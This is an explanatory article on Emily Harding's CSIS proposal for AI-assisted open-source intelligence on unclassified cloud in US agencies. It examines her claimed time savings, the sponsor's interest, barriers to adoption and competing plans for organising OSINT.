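# Emily Harding's OSCAR proposal for AI-enabled open-source intelligence in the US agencies

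## What the OSCAR report proposed

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that agencies produce only from publicly or commercially available information. In January 2022, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a report on how the United States should produce it. *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR* argued that the US intelligence community (IC), a group of 18 government organisations, should process open-source material with AI tools on unclassified cloud, meaning commercial computing and storage that holds no classified information. OSCAR, short for open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting, is Harding's name for a hypothetical capability of this kind. JARVIS is Tony Stark's software assistant in the *Iron Man* films, and Harding suggested that every analyst could have a modest version of it.

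### Public information in agencies built for secrets

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the IC, gives the official definition of OSINT in its *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*. The definition also requires the intelligence to address a specific priority, requirement or gap, so publicly or commercially available information is not OSINT on its own. Publicly available information is anything that anyone can lawfully see, such as news, broadcasts and public social media posts. Commercially available information is data that anyone can buy, such as satellite images or data brokers' records.

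US open-source intelligence work is older than the CIA. Favere (2024), in *Debating Open Source*, dates its start to 26 February 1941, when the Roosevelt administration set up the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service on the model of BBC Monitoring. The service listened to foreign broadcasts and translated them, and it passed to the CIA after the war. Its successor there, the Open Source Enterprise, now does much of the IC's open-source work. It has moved repeatedly within the CIA and ODNI, according to CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*. A speaker quoted in Nextgov's *Russian Invasion Highlights Growing Importance of Open Source Intelligence* (2022) recalled that OSINT had traditionally meant translating foreign documents and had ranked below intelligence from clandestine sources.

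Harding explained OSINT's low standing in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. She argued that governments created intelligence agencies to discover what adversaries try to hide. Generations of leaders therefore reserved the agencies' rare abilities for risky secret operations and assumed that policymakers would get the rest from the *Washington Post* or cable news. She thought this had once been sensible. Rasmussen's *How Open Source Limitations Must Be Overcome* (2024) adds an organisational reason. For seven decades the agencies treated open sources as an input to classified reports, and they placed most of their OSINT functions in collection or technology offices, apart from the analysts who write reports.

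Those analysts do most of their work on classified networks, which officials call the high side. These networks are closed, and software needs security approval before anyone can run it there. Most of the data, as Rasmussen points out, is on the unclassified networks, or low side. All-source analysts combine secret and open reporting into assessments for officials, and they have to finish this work on the high side because the final text contains secrets. Much of Harding's proposal concerns how much of the earlier work could happen on the low side.

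Harding spent nearly 20 years in government, according to her biography for a panel run by The Cipher Brief (2022). She started at the CIA as a leadership analyst, then managed analysts, and led the agency's Iraq Group while the Islamic State was trying to take over Iraq and Syria. She also served at the White House, including as director for Iran, and then became deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, where she led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. For the report, she drew on her time as an analyst, according to CSIS's *AI Revolution in the Intelligence Community*, and on interviews with former senior officials and with specialists in intelligence and cloud computing, according to Defense One's *New Report Offers Glimpse Of How AI Will Remake Spywork*. Favere, who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source unit, complains that few prominent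 advocates of change have been OSINT officers. Harding's biography lists no such post either, but she had used open-source material as an analyst and managed others who had to use it quickly.

### Three developments and one network

Harding's case starts from three changes, the first of which is growth in the amount and variety of public and commercial data. In The Cipher Brief, she gives the example of a Russian operative who has a public page on VKontakte, a Russian social network, and also appears in a photograph a tourist posted on Twitter. Companies such as Planet, Maxar and HawkEye 360 now sell satellite coverage that only wealthy states could once obtain. Defense One's account of the report also lists traffic information, public sensors, chat-room messages and obtainable telephone metadata, most of which would mean nothing to a person reading it item by item.

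The second change is unclassified cloud computing, which lets an agency rent more storage and processing when it needs them, on a scale that Harding thinks the IC has never matched on its own systems. The third, which she calls the crux, is AI that can read, see and write in limited ways. Agencies could adapt commercial tools to search images, articles and reports, build a structured database from them, and sort the contents into categories chosen by an analyst or found by the software. For example, an image-recognition program that learns to find cats on YouTube can also be trained to find Chinese naval vessels in drone footage.

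Harding presents the data, the AI software and cloud storage as one development because each is of little use alone. No human staff could read all the data. The software needs large amounts of data and computing power in one place, and cloud storage without the software would hold more than anyone has time to read. Mitchell, Mariani and colleagues made a similar point in a 2019 paper for the consulting firm Deloitte, comparing AI to a flour mill that produces little without grain.

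Using an *unclassified* cloud is a separate step, and it is the distinctive part of the proposal. Agencies could in principle copy public data onto classified networks and run their AI there, and they had often copied the data. Harding calls the practice slow, expensive and limited. Someone has to move the data and keep it current. The agency then needs its own storage and processing for material that is already on commercial machines, and each commercial AI tool has to pass a long security approval before it can be used on the copy. Defense One quotes the report as calling this habit "recreating the internet in a classified environment." If the data stays on unclassified networks, agencies can run the tools there instead.

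This argument is strongest for bulk data. An item for the president also draws on classified sources, so the open-source part would still have to move to classified systems at some point. Under OSCAR, that transfer would consist of a few pages and their references instead of a mass of raw data. It is harder to tell how much money this would save, since the op-ed doesn't estimate the cost of either approach.

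Defense One mentions two steps the agencies had already taken: the digital directorate that the CIA set up in 2015, and MARS, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) program that applies AI and cloud computing to open-source material. Harding judged such steps small compared with the amount of data and the speed at which others could analyse it. She was thinking of China, which was training data scientists and building AI to exploit what it collected, and of private firms, which she thought might come to assess fast-moving events sooner than the IC.

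### Two or three hours to write for the president

Harding described OSCAR most clearly in a spring 2022 interview with Janes, a defence intelligence company. She said that as a manager she had often had to give analysts two or three hours to write an item for the President's Daily Brief, a classified digest for the president. She remembered analysts turning pale because they knew how much they had to read to find the few facts that mattered.

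If troops suddenly moved towards a border, for example, OSCAR would already be gathering local news, social media posts and commercial satellite images on the unclassified cloud. Natural language processing would translate foreign text into English, and machine vision would search the images for vehicles and units. The software would then sort the results by place, time and type, and flag the few items that looked new or unusual. Harding put most weight on this flagging. She wanted an assistant that would filter out irrelevant material and direct the analyst to what needed attention.

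Summary and drafting come next. Harding told Janes that one company's product could reduce a large body of information to key points and write a short article from them. Another, which began in counterterrorism, could find patterns in material from several formats and summarise it. A newcomer to a subject might catch up on the last two weeks of events by reading a 20-page paper in half an hour, rather than spending two hours or even a week.

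Harding expected the draft to be imperfect and without insight, but to supply what she called the bones. The analyst would still have to decide whether the video was authentic and the sources reliable, compare the open material with the secret reporting, ask what was missing, and work out what the movement meant for the president's decision. Later in the same interview, she called this work the IC's real craft and contrasted it with that of amateurs who were then publishing poor judgments about Ukraine based on a few pictures.

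In 2022, Harding thought that technology "sitting on the shelf" could take the agencies about 80% of the way to what she proposed. That figure was an experienced person's untested impression and covered only the technology. She attributed most of the remaining difficulty to culture, security rules and procurement. One of her hosts, a former DIA officer, was more doubtful, saying the agencies were a long way from knowing at what stage a human should check the automated work. Her optimism about the software was sound. OSIRIS, a CIA tool that applies generative AI to open sources, reached initial operation in 2023, according to *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*.

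### The 364 hours

CSIS's summary of the report states that a capability like OSCAR could save an IC analyst as much as 364 hours a year, "by some estimates." The estimate comes from the Deloitte paper *The future of intelligence analysis*, by Mitchell, Mariani and colleagues, which gives the same figure in nearly the same words. That saving would equal 45.5 eight-hour days a year or, spread over 52 weeks, seven hours of each 40-hour week (17.5%).

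The figure is a model's estimate of what might happen if agencies adopted AI at scale, and "as much as" marks it as an upper estimate. Nobody timed analysts at work to produce it. Mitchell and colleagues started with the US Department of Labor's description of the intelligence analyst's occupation. That description was based on very few survey responses, so they added tasks from similar jobs, such as that of an investigative police officer. They divided the tasks between two types of analyst, gave each task a rough level of effort, and used an algorithm from earlier Deloitte research to estimate how suitable each task was for automation. Tasks that need social skill, creativity or physical dexterity score lower.

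The estimate also covers more work than OSCAR would do. Deloitte's 364 hours assume AI in everything an all-source analyst does, from planning and collection to administration, but Harding's report applies the figure to OSCAR, which would work only on open sources. OSCAR could save all those hours only if nearly all the automatable work involved open sources, and that cannot be right for an analyst who spends much of the day on secret reporting. Harding's op-ed goes further and promises hundreds of hours to "nearly every IC employee," although the Deloitte figure is for all-source analysts.

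Then there is the time that the machine itself takes up. Mitchell and colleagues warn that AI could consume more of an analyst's time than it frees, and cite electronic health records, which saved time for nurses and clerks while doctors spent longer documenting each visit. They expect the checking of AI output to be a new and continuous task in intelligence, since foreign governments may try to fool the software. Their estimate starts from a list of tasks that people already do, so this extra work has to come off the total:

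net saving = 364 hours − (number of outputs checked × extra checking time for each)

The 364-hour figure leaves out the time an analyst would spend checking machine-written summaries against their sources, which could greatly reduce the saving. In a hypothetical example, an analyst saves the full 364 hours before checking and receives two summaries on each of 230 working days, or 460 a year. If checking each summary takes 15 extra minutes, it takes 115 hours a year, and the saving falls to 249 hours, about 12% of the work year. At 30 minutes per summary, the saving falls to 134 hours, or 6.4%, and at a little over 47 minutes it disappears.

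Hours of labour are a poor measure of whether the two-hour deadline can be met, because the delay may lie elsewhere. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, or for someone to validate the sourcing and approve the product. Mitchell and colleagues thought the main benefit of the time saved would be that analysts could spend longer with colleagues and decision-makers, and they did not expect smaller staffs or budgets.

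### Amazon's part in the report

Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, paid for the report. It had also paid for *Sparking a Revolution in Open Source Intelligence*, the public CSIS discussion that introduced the subject in December 2021. Sean Roche, the company's director of national security for its international public-sector business, spoke at that event, and Harding told Janes that he contributed to the report. Roche had been the CIA's associate deputy director for digital innovation from 2015 to 2019, so he knew the agency's systems from the inside, but his employer also had a commercial interest in the subject.

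Amazon, the sponsor, stood to gain if the agencies took the advice. That does not prove that Amazon dictated a conclusion, nor does it make the reasoning wrong. Anyone can confirm that public data has multiplied and that software can sort it. But cloud sales depend on two claims that warrant independent evidence, that commercial cloud costs less than copying data to classified networks and that it is safe enough for intelligence work. On safety, Harding recounted that Roche compared the cloud to an airliner, which people board without knowing the pilot because they trust the aircraft and the crew's training.

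## Why agencies were slow, and what Harding recommended

Harding thought most of the technology for OSCAR already existed in 2022, so she looked elsewhere for the cause of the delay. While preparing the report, she surveyed experts from universities, technology and government, asking which of several problems was the core obstacle. She told Janes she made "a key mistake" by including a last option for an amorphous culture problem, with the note that none of the other answers captured the whole problem by itself. Most of the experts chose that option.

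That option combined two opinions. An expert who blamed the agencies' culture would pick it, and so would one who thought security rules and procurement mattered equally, because every other answer named a single cause. Harding had also chosen the respondents herself. The result therefore shows little more than that most of this group did not think any one item on the list explained the delay, and it cannot be used to rank the obstacles. Harding used it as a reason to ask what people meant by culture. She concluded that they meant working analysts' demand for new tools and the policies that obstructed it.

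### Analysts with no time to ask for tools

Daily deadlines come first in government. Analysts who must answer a question the same day have no time to learn or experiment with new tools, so they do not ask for them. Harding thought pressure from analysts could change some of the policies that kept the tools out, but that pressure never built up.

*The Analytic Edge*, an earlier brief from Harding's think tank, CSIS, attributes the slowness partly to the tools. It describes analysts in 2020 as overwhelmed by the number of "AI solutions" on offer, unimpressed by their value for strategic analysis, and returning under deadline to a small set of trusted secret sources. If this is right, spare time would not have created demand for the tools unless they also improved. Favere, citing Harding's report, calls all-source analysts' likely unwillingness to use AI for open-source research a critical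 barrier.

Money and habit both slowed agencies' adoption of open-source intelligence (OSINT). Harding writes, in a passage quoted by Nextgov, that new funding for OSINT often means taking funds from existing, proven systems, which bureaucracies hate to do. Harry Kemsley, the president of Janes and one of her hosts, worried that agencies had taught analysts to treat only classified material as usable. In *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, Pulju (2024) describes a roundtable at which one practitioner criticised the templates for listing sources in the President's Daily Brief, which encourage analysts to name only a few sources and favour reports that an agency has formally disseminated. Much open-source material has never been formally disseminated, so analysts tend to list a few secret reports instead.

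Harding's remedy was for leaders to accept failure openly. The head of an agency might tell staff that they aren't trying hard enough if fewer than 20% of their projects fail, or that they should go ahead with a project despite some security risk. If a trial then goes wrong, the officer who approved it can point to the leader's instruction, which Harding calls "top cover." The 20% figure was an illustration, and she did not say how she would count a failure. Favere reports that RAND researchers also identified leaders' messages as a key way to change the agencies' culture.

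Middle managers can still block changes that senior leaders have approved. Harding's other host, the former DIA officer, called them "the frozen middle", people who are very good at their jobs, have always done them a certain way and do not want to change. He thought reformers had to win these managers over, because young analysts who wanted to experiment tended to leave when nobody let them. He also thought analysts would ask what a change offered them, so a new tool had to make their work better or easier, and someone had to reward them for using it.

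Harding's proposal removes a punishment, but it doesn't reward analysts or give them more time. Her later suggestions partly address the lack of reward. At the roundtable in June 2024, she proposed that a senior champion regularly publicise OSINT successes, and that agencies post "rock star" OSINT officers to other units to raise respect for the work.

### Security officers and the unclassified cloud

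Harding said that security officers act with good intentions. The problem is their incentives, since nobody in that profession is promoted for taking big risks. Officers have to answer for a breach of a cloud service they approved, but they rarely hear about the reports that analysts missed because they refused one. The vocabulary also makes refusal more likely, because "cloud" means that somebody else controls the machines and "unclassified" suggests to a security officer that anyone can read what is on them.

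In her article for The Cipher Brief, Harding recommended that agencies place security officers with cloud providers for short tours. She told Janes the purpose was demystification. People judging the risk of something they don't understand tend to say no, which is also safer for their careers. On a tour, the officer would see what protections the provider uses and how it trains its staff, and could then judge the service itself.

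Roche compared the cloud to an airliner and an agency's own network to a small Cessna flown by a friend. Agencies trusted their own networks because they knew the people in charge. The tours would give officers a reason to trust a provider they did not know.

This plan has two weaknesses. The officer would be learning about a product from the company that wants to sell it, and a better-informed officer would still have to apply the old rules. The former DIA officer thought security was the biggest obstacle and mostly blamed policy, since security staff only enact what others have written. Agencies also had different accreditation rules, and he thought ODNI would have to set common ones in the United States.

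Harding goes further, according to Defense One's summary, and argues that unclassified cloud can be more secure than a classified network because more people are watching it for intrusions at any given time. This is plausible for detecting attacks, since a large provider sees attempts against many customers and can use what it learns from one to protect the rest. But a classified network gets much of its protection from being closed to the outside, and the number of people watching does not measure that protection.

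The airliner comparison is also incomplete because an agency, unlike a passenger, has to control access to its own data and supervise its contractors. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that four agencies, including the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, varied in how fully they carried out three key cloud security practices and made contractors comply. These were not spy agencies, but the finding applies to any organisation that rents its computing.

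In her report, Harding asks the agencies to "accept a small amount of risk" in return for faster reporting. The size of that risk became a practical question in November 2026, when a breach of an unclassified open-source system came to light.

### What a search gives away

Security officers objected that even if public data is harmless, an adversary who saw an analyst's searches could work out US intelligence priorities. Harding told Nextgov that the intelligence community traditionally believed you shouldn't ask a question in the open unless you need to.

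Harding argued that a breach would do less damage than officers fear, because some priorities are so obvious that a search reveals almost nothing, and agencies can disguise the rest. Someone at the 2024 roundtable joked that a person could guess the topics on the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the official list of what the agencies should cover, in about 10 minutes.

This works for topics but less well for details. Beijing already knows that the United States follows its navy, but a sudden run of searches about one engineer at one shipyard would reveal which lead the analysts had found and roughly when. The agency would need to disguise such searches, which Pulju notes costs money. One simple method is to have the software send decoys with every real search. With nine convincing decoys, an intruder reading the log would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the real search, but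 the agency would have to run ten searches to get one answer.

A system like OSCAR could also reduce the exposure by gathering material in bulk beforehand. Analysts could then search the agency's own collection, and the source websites would never receive their queries. An intruder inside the agency's cloud account could still see those queries.

A drawback of bulk collection is that the agency would hold more information about ordinary people. Harding told Nextgov that the IC should not "vacuum up" all available open-source information, an approach she attributed to China, and her report recommends a clear framework of ethics and governance principles for the technology. The framework would have to set how much to collect ahead of any search, since a larger collection hides searches better but intrudes on more people. At the roundtable, she called Americans' privacy a "third rail" with Congress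 that the IC should not touch.

### How the agencies buy software

Every company Harding asked about its work on such tools named government contracting as the major impediment. Two former CIA officers also blamed outdated procurement rules, along with security restrictions, in The Cipher Brief's *The intelligence community can tackle open source data*. Harding traces part of the problem to how contracting officers define success. They consider a contract good if it finishes on time, under budget and exactly to the original specifications, even if nobody uses the software.

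Harding wanted the IC and Congress to carry out a zero-based review of software buying. Such a review starts with no rules and requires a fresh justification for each one before restoring it, rather than amending the existing rules. Congress has to take part because some of the rules are law. Harding told Janes that her recommendations needed only "some pretty small tweaks and some courage," but this review would take much more.

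She also wanted a new policy requiring any agency that preferred to build software in-house to prove that its version was obviously better than commercial products in performance, cost, efficiency and security. The policy targets the assumption that anything made outside government probably isn't good enough. But Harding did not ask for matching proof from an agency that wants to buy, although a purchase can also turn out badly, for example if the agency comes to depend on one vendor and the price rises.

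According to Defense One, the report recommends giving ODNI wider authority to buy cloud and machine-learning products for the government. One contract could then serve several agencies. However, at the 2024 roundtable, the heads of the CIA's and DIA's open-source units said that earlier attempts to lower data prices by centralising procurement had had little success.

A cloud product also needs security approval through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Under a 2022 law, the program provides a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing cloud services that process unclassified government information. Once a provider has gone through the assessment, other agencies can reuse the result. Harding complained in 2022 that finishing this process in 18 months was considered extremely fast, which she called ridiculous given how fast technology moves.

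FedRAMP has become much faster since then. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) reported that authorisations had taken over a year on average in mid-2024 and now took about five weeks. This figure is not directly comparable with Harding's 18 months, because it appears to cover only the program's own review queue, as FedRAMP (2025) described it, and not the preparation beforehand. A quicker route called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with measured security indicators, opened in June 2026. Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, reported that the older route will close in June 2027. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the AI company Perplexity had gained the first full 20x certification at the level meant for common enterprise services, and that nearly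 100 other products had begun the process by November.

### One tool under two contracts

Harding's most practical buying recommendation was to replace statements of work with statements of objectives. A statement of work sets out the tasks and products that the vendor must deliver, often in detail. A statement of objectives describes the result the agency needs and lets bidders propose how to reach it. Suppose an agency wants a tool that translates and summarises foreign news. The two contracts might look like this:

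| | Statement of work | Statement of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency fixes | Three languages, a named translation engine, a 200-word summary of each article, delivery in 18 months | An analyst can find and check the day's important news in those three languages within 30 minutes; security rules and a budget |
| What the vendor may change | Nothing on the list, unless the agency amends the contract | The engine, the form of the summaries and the order of work |
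| If a better engine appears in month six | The vendor keeps the old one or asks for an amendment | The vendor switches and repeats the agreed test |
| What counts as success | The tool matches the list | The tool passes the test |

DoD's *Statement of Objectives* for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, was meant to "maximize Offeror flexibility," but it also contained requirements and metrics. The IC had moved in the opposite direction on a cloud purchase of its own. According to the change log in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020), officials had converted the September 2019 draft from a statement of objectives to a statement of work by the following February.

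A statement of objectives depends heavily on how the agency measures success. Suppose the agency replaces the 30-minute test with something easier to count, and requires the tool to summarise 98% of articles correctly. One day the tool processes 1,000 articles, five of which report an unusual movement of troops. It summarises 985 correctly, or 98.5%, so the vendor has met the contract and owes nothing more. But if the 15 errors include all five of those reports, the analyst has missed the only news that mattered. A statement of work could fail in the same way, but the agency would at least have the features it had specified.

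Analysts could write a better test by choosing past days on which they know what mattered, running the tool on each day's news, and counting how many of the important items it found and how long the checking took. Harding wanted analysts, operators and support staff to take part in buying decisions, to keep purchases close to what users need. She also wanted the IC to retrain acquisition officers to understand how quickly emerging technology changes and to look for flexibility in contracts. Training would have to come with a new definition of success, because officers whose superiors still reward an exact match with the specifications have an incentive to write those specifications back into the objectives.

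## How the report was received, and the rival proposals

The first coverage of Harding's report was friendly and included almost no criticism. Defense One summarised it in January 2022 without quoting anyone who disagreed. In March, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Nextgov presented the war as showing what OSINT could do. Its main source besides Harding was Kari Bingen, a former Pentagon intelligence official who had become chief strategy officer of the satellite company HawkEye 360. Bingen described the same three changes as Harding, in data, AI and cloud computing, but put more weight on trust. She thought agencies needed to know where a provider's data came from, and that this would take closer working relationships.

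Harry Kemsley of Janes told Harding that he agreed with the report at every turn of the page. Janes sells OSINT and HawkEye 360 sells data, so their praise is weak evidence. The Janes hosts' reservations deserve more weight because they ran against Janes's interest. Kemsley's co-host, the former DIA officer, called the AI part "a little bit of a red herring" because he doubted that the agencies were in a position to benefit from it. Kemsley said technology suppliers had promised him a lot during his career and delivered far less.

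An opinion article in The Cipher Brief that year disputed the diagnosis without naming Harding. It called blaming the workforce's culture "a cop-out", arguing that the community's leaders had chosen the structure, the heavy classification and the habit of studying the internet from a distance. In 2022 Harding did ask leaders to accept more risk, but her remedies left the structure mostly unchanged.

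### An OSINT officer's criticism

The most searching criticism came from inside the field, in Favere's review of the public debate for *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. She sorted the proposals into three camps: outsource OSINT, strengthen the existing units, or create a new agency. She put Harding's report in the second camp, but criticised all three because most of the prominent advocates have never done OSINT work themselves and concentrate on technology and organisation charts.

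They therefore skip the questions that she and her colleagues argued about for years: how much cleaning and organising open-source data needs before other analysts can use it, which formats and delivery systems would get OSINT to those analysts when they need it, and how specialists' knowledge can help to find gaps in collection at scale. The biggest question was whether the craft should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of foreign media, languages, cultures and history.

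Favere considers AI promising but thinks few people understand it. She calls AI-enabled OSINT a "shiny object" that deserves "healthy skepticism." She regards senior leaders' failure to act so far as healthy, because nobody has explained the need clearly enough to justify the expense and disruption. Yet she ends by urging OSINT leaders to force a solution, since she thinks wider understanding will never come without direction from the top. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an order from above could impose the wrong answer if nobody has yet made the case.

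These criticisms don't name Harding, but the scepticism about AI applies fully to OSCAR. The charge of neglecting practitioners' questions applies only in part, because Harding has a good answer on delivery. OSCAR starts from an analyst with two or three hours to write, and in her 2024 commentary for CSIS she added that OSINT needs its own distribution system, since the present one carries classified reports to people with clearances.

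In her article in The Cipher Brief, Harding left curation to software. By 2024 she was calling the structuring of data "boring, expensive, and totally necessary", though she did not say how much would be enough. She says least about expertise. She told Janes that the IC trains its analysts rigorously to question evidence, but did not say how many linguists or regional specialists OSCAR would need. Machine translation makes such expertise more important, because an analyst who cannot read the original may not notice what the software has missed.

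Officials have not agreed either. Brad Ahlskog, who runs DIA's OSINT centre, said the agency had put the centre in a technical collection directorate because its officers' skills fitted better there. Randy Nixon, the head of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, pointed out that much of the most useful public material is still in print and on radio and television. Agencies could compare technical skills with regional expertise by giving data specialists, regional experts and mixed teams the same software and past events, and checking which team missed least.

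### Four speakers, and a fifth plan

Nixon and Ahlskog made these remarks at the June 2024 roundtable held by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. About two dozen practitioners and thinkers attended, and four speakers each argued for a different way to organise OSINT. According to Pulju, the center asked the speakers to "push the bounds" of their cases, so their arguments may go further than their own views.

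Harding argued for strengthening the federated approach, in which each agency keeps its own OSINT unit and the CIA and ODNI coordinate. The Open Source Enterprise would lead, with more money, more authority and wider use of AI. Her best argument was that the agencies' customers, such as troops in combat and officials in the White House, need different products, and separate units can tailor their work to each. She thought a new agency would disrupt the work while it formed, complicate an already sprawling community, and be no more likely to get adequate money or authority.

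Kristin Wood, a former CIA officer who had been a deputy director of the Open Source Enterprise's predecessor, thought the government could not keep up with the thousands of organisations that now gather and analyse data. She proposed a small non-profit consortium to scan this market, vet sources, set prices and pass data to the agencies. Her article with William Usher in The Cipher Brief, *The Intelligence Community 'Can' Tackle Open-Source Data in a Hyper-Connected World*, models the consortium on In-Q-Tel, a government-funded non-profit that finds new technology for the IC. Wood and Usher expected it to deliver products within a year. A mistake would also do little harm, since the consortium would be small and could operate alongside any of the other arrangements.

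Sam Gordy, president of Janes's US business, wanted companies to do nearly all the collection and analysis, work for which Janes would be an obvious candidate. He argued that companies pay less for staff and security and can add people in a crisis, so the government would not have to maintain a team for every country "just in case." The IC could then reserve its spies and satellites for information nobody else can obtain. He said Janes rates the access and credibility of about 700 people who give it information and keeps a record of their reliability.

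Usher (2024), a former senior CIA officer, argued in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* for a 19th intelligence agency, whose main job would be to acquire, organise and share data. Other agencies would do most of the analysis at first, as they already do with images from the satellites that the National Reconnaissance Office operates. The new agency's staff, many without clearances, would work mainly on unclassified networks and could deal freely with companies. Its own budget and director would give OSINT a standing that a unit inside the CIA lacks.

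According to an editor's note, the center asked Usher to argue this side, but he had supported a similar plan before. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting a public-private partnership immediately and creating a dedicated open-source body later, so Wood's plan and Usher's could be two stages of one reform.

A fifth plan, from George Mason University, is Gauthier's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025). It proposes an agency outside the IC that avoids security clearances on principle and has a seat on the National Security Council. Gauthier cites Harding's 2024 commentary to support his argument that OSINT has outgrown the classified networks, although she draws the opposite conclusion about structure. His agency would also detect and counter bias in the mainstream media, which would put a body under the president in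 charge of judging the press.

| Proposal | Staff and money | Who would choose the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger federated approach (Harding) | More of both, with no figure | Each agency, with the Open Source Enterprise coordinating |
| Consortium (Wood) | About $20 million to run; 20–30 private staff and a few officials | The consortium, to meet the agencies' needs |
| Outsourcing (Gordy) | Fewer officials, more money for contracts | Each agency |
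| New agency inside the IC (Usher) | 2,000–3,000 people; over $1 billion | The new agency |
| New agency outside the IC (Gauthier) | 100 people and $100 million to start, a quarter of each moved from existing bodies | The new agency, with a small unit in each IC agency |

These budgets are hard to compare. Wood's $20 million would operate the consortium, but it is unclear who would pay for the data. Gauthier's starting budget comes to $1 million per employee, while $1 billion for Usher's agency would be roughly $330,000 to $500,000 per employee, so the two budgets probably cover different mixes of salaries and purchases.

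### How much OSINT could cover

Jason Barrett, ODNI's OSINT executive, told the roundtable that OSINT could satisfy 60–70% of US intelligence requirements. Ahlskog suggested that the share might be as high as 80%. Both officials are responsible for OSINT, and no published count supports their estimates. In *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, a reply from the CIA's digital directorate, Richard quotes Barrett as saying that OSINT can "help address" 60–70% of requirements, which is a much easier standard to meet than satisfying them.

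Older figures depend just as heavily on what people count. *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency* (Scott, 2024) quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal as saying that 80% of the information the United States needed in the Cold War was secret. But David Gries, writing in the CIA's journal in 1991, argued that open sources already provided 80% of analysts' information. Both could be right if analysts had plenty of open material but lacked most of the secrets policymakers wanted.

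Measuring how well open sources can meet intelligence requirements would take a random sample of real ones. One team could answer them from open sources alone and another from everything available. The officials who had asked the questions could then judge whether each answer was good enough, without knowing which team wrote it. The IC would have to repeat the test because the supply of open information could change. All four roundtable plans assume it will keep growing, but Pulju doubts that this is certain. China has been closing off information, and in July 2024 Russia banned its soldiers from using personal phones at the front after press reports that phone metadata was revealing battles.

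### OSINT inside a secret agency

Supporters of an independent open-source agency argue that an agency built around secrets will always put them first. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor, and Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director, compared OSINT's place in the CIA to keeping the air force within the army. Scott, a former Australian intelligence official, notes that ODNI first set the goal of making OSINT the "first resort" in 2006, yet nearly two decades later the IC was only starting to establish common training standards. He also quotes a 2022 RAND study, based partly on interviews with recently departed intelligence leaders, which concluded that "open-source is not working, it is not getting better."

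Scott thinks the strongest objection to a separate agency is that it would split OSINT from the secret reporting it should be combined with. He replies that human, signals and satellite intelligence each have a dedicated agency, even though they differ less from one another than OSINT does from all of them. But officers in those agencies have clearances and can read each other's reports. Usher says that in his experience, customers rarely ask for unclassified assessments and want the best analysis from whatever sources exist. Gauthier's staff would have no clearances, so they could contribute to such work only from a distance, while Usher's agency would keep some secure rooms for it.

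Officials in the present system object to the disruption and delay. Richard, the second most senior official in the CIA's digital directorate, expects a reorganisation to require six months to a year of clarifying roles and building structures, which he thinks is time the United States cannot spare during its competition with China. In GovConWire's *‘Everyone Is Using OSINT’* (2024), Ahlskog argues that every intelligence discipline uses open sources daily and that centralising the work would pull it away from the missions it serves. He exaggerated in claiming that "the entire OSINT community inside the government" doubted a new agency would succeed, since Chris Rasmussen, an OSINT practitioner at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has campaigned for one, including in The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances*. Richard and Ahlskog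 work for the two agencies that would lose staff to the one Usher proposes.

Budget history could narrow the disagreement. Barrett called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for OSINT funding, and Nixon said OSINT budgets had been falling, though both acknowledged that agencies may record some open-source spending under other names. For the first half of that decade, the main OSINT unit formally belonged to ODNI but was housed in the CIA. From 2015, it belonged to the CIA. If a consistent count showed that spending fell under both arrangements, the change in formal ownership probably made little difference.

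Neither arrangement is a test of full independence. Imagery, which the government consolidated into a single agency in 1996, is a closer comparison. Usher's case would be stronger if imagery's share of spending and its use in finished reports rose faster after that than those of disciplines that stayed in their existing agencies.

### One buyer or many

Nixon acknowledged to Federal News Network that several agencies have sometimes paid for the same data, and an official told Breaking Defense that the ideal was to "purchase it once and share." Usher expects his agency to use its size to push prices down as well. Nixon and Ahlskog, who had seen earlier attempts at this achieve little, were sceptical. They already could not afford all the commercial data that agencies wanted.

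Both sides could be right, depending on how many companies sell the data. Suppose five agencies each pay $2 million for the same data, or $10 million in all. If two companies offer equivalent data, a central buyer can make them compete and perhaps get one shared licence for $6 million. If only one company has it, that company knows what the five agencies were paying and may ask $9.5 million. The office that negotiated that deal could easily cost more than the $500,000 it saved.

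The officials gave no prices, but the IC's contract records should contain them. Auditors could compare the total cost of each dataset before and after it moved to a shared licence, for the same users and rights, and separate datasets with one seller from those with several. This comparison would not settle whether to create an agency, because agencies can also share purchases under the federated approach, as Harding's 2024 commentary recommends. Gordy's promised savings need a different check, because under outsourcing the IC would start paying for public material that the Open Source Enterprise now collects itself.

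### Rank or control of the budget

All four speakers wanted a clear leader for OSINT and thought the CIA director, who formally manages the discipline, had too many other duties. Harding argued that rank and symbols count for more in Washington than formal authority over budgets. She suggested making the Open Source Enterprise a directorate, so that its chief would report to the CIA director as an equal of the heads of operations and analysis. Her alternative was a Senate-confirmed post in ODNI. Gordy wanted a leader with the power to move resources. Usher would give his director most of the OSINT money and the authority to approve, change or block other agencies' data purchases.

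Harding herself described the ODNI executive's power to direct or compel as limited in a commentary that spring, which gives her opponents an argument. A grander title would not by itself stop an agency from spending OSINT money on something else. Participants thought this a real danger, and most doubted that giving each agency a budget for buying OSINT would work, because they expected the agencies to find ways to divert it.

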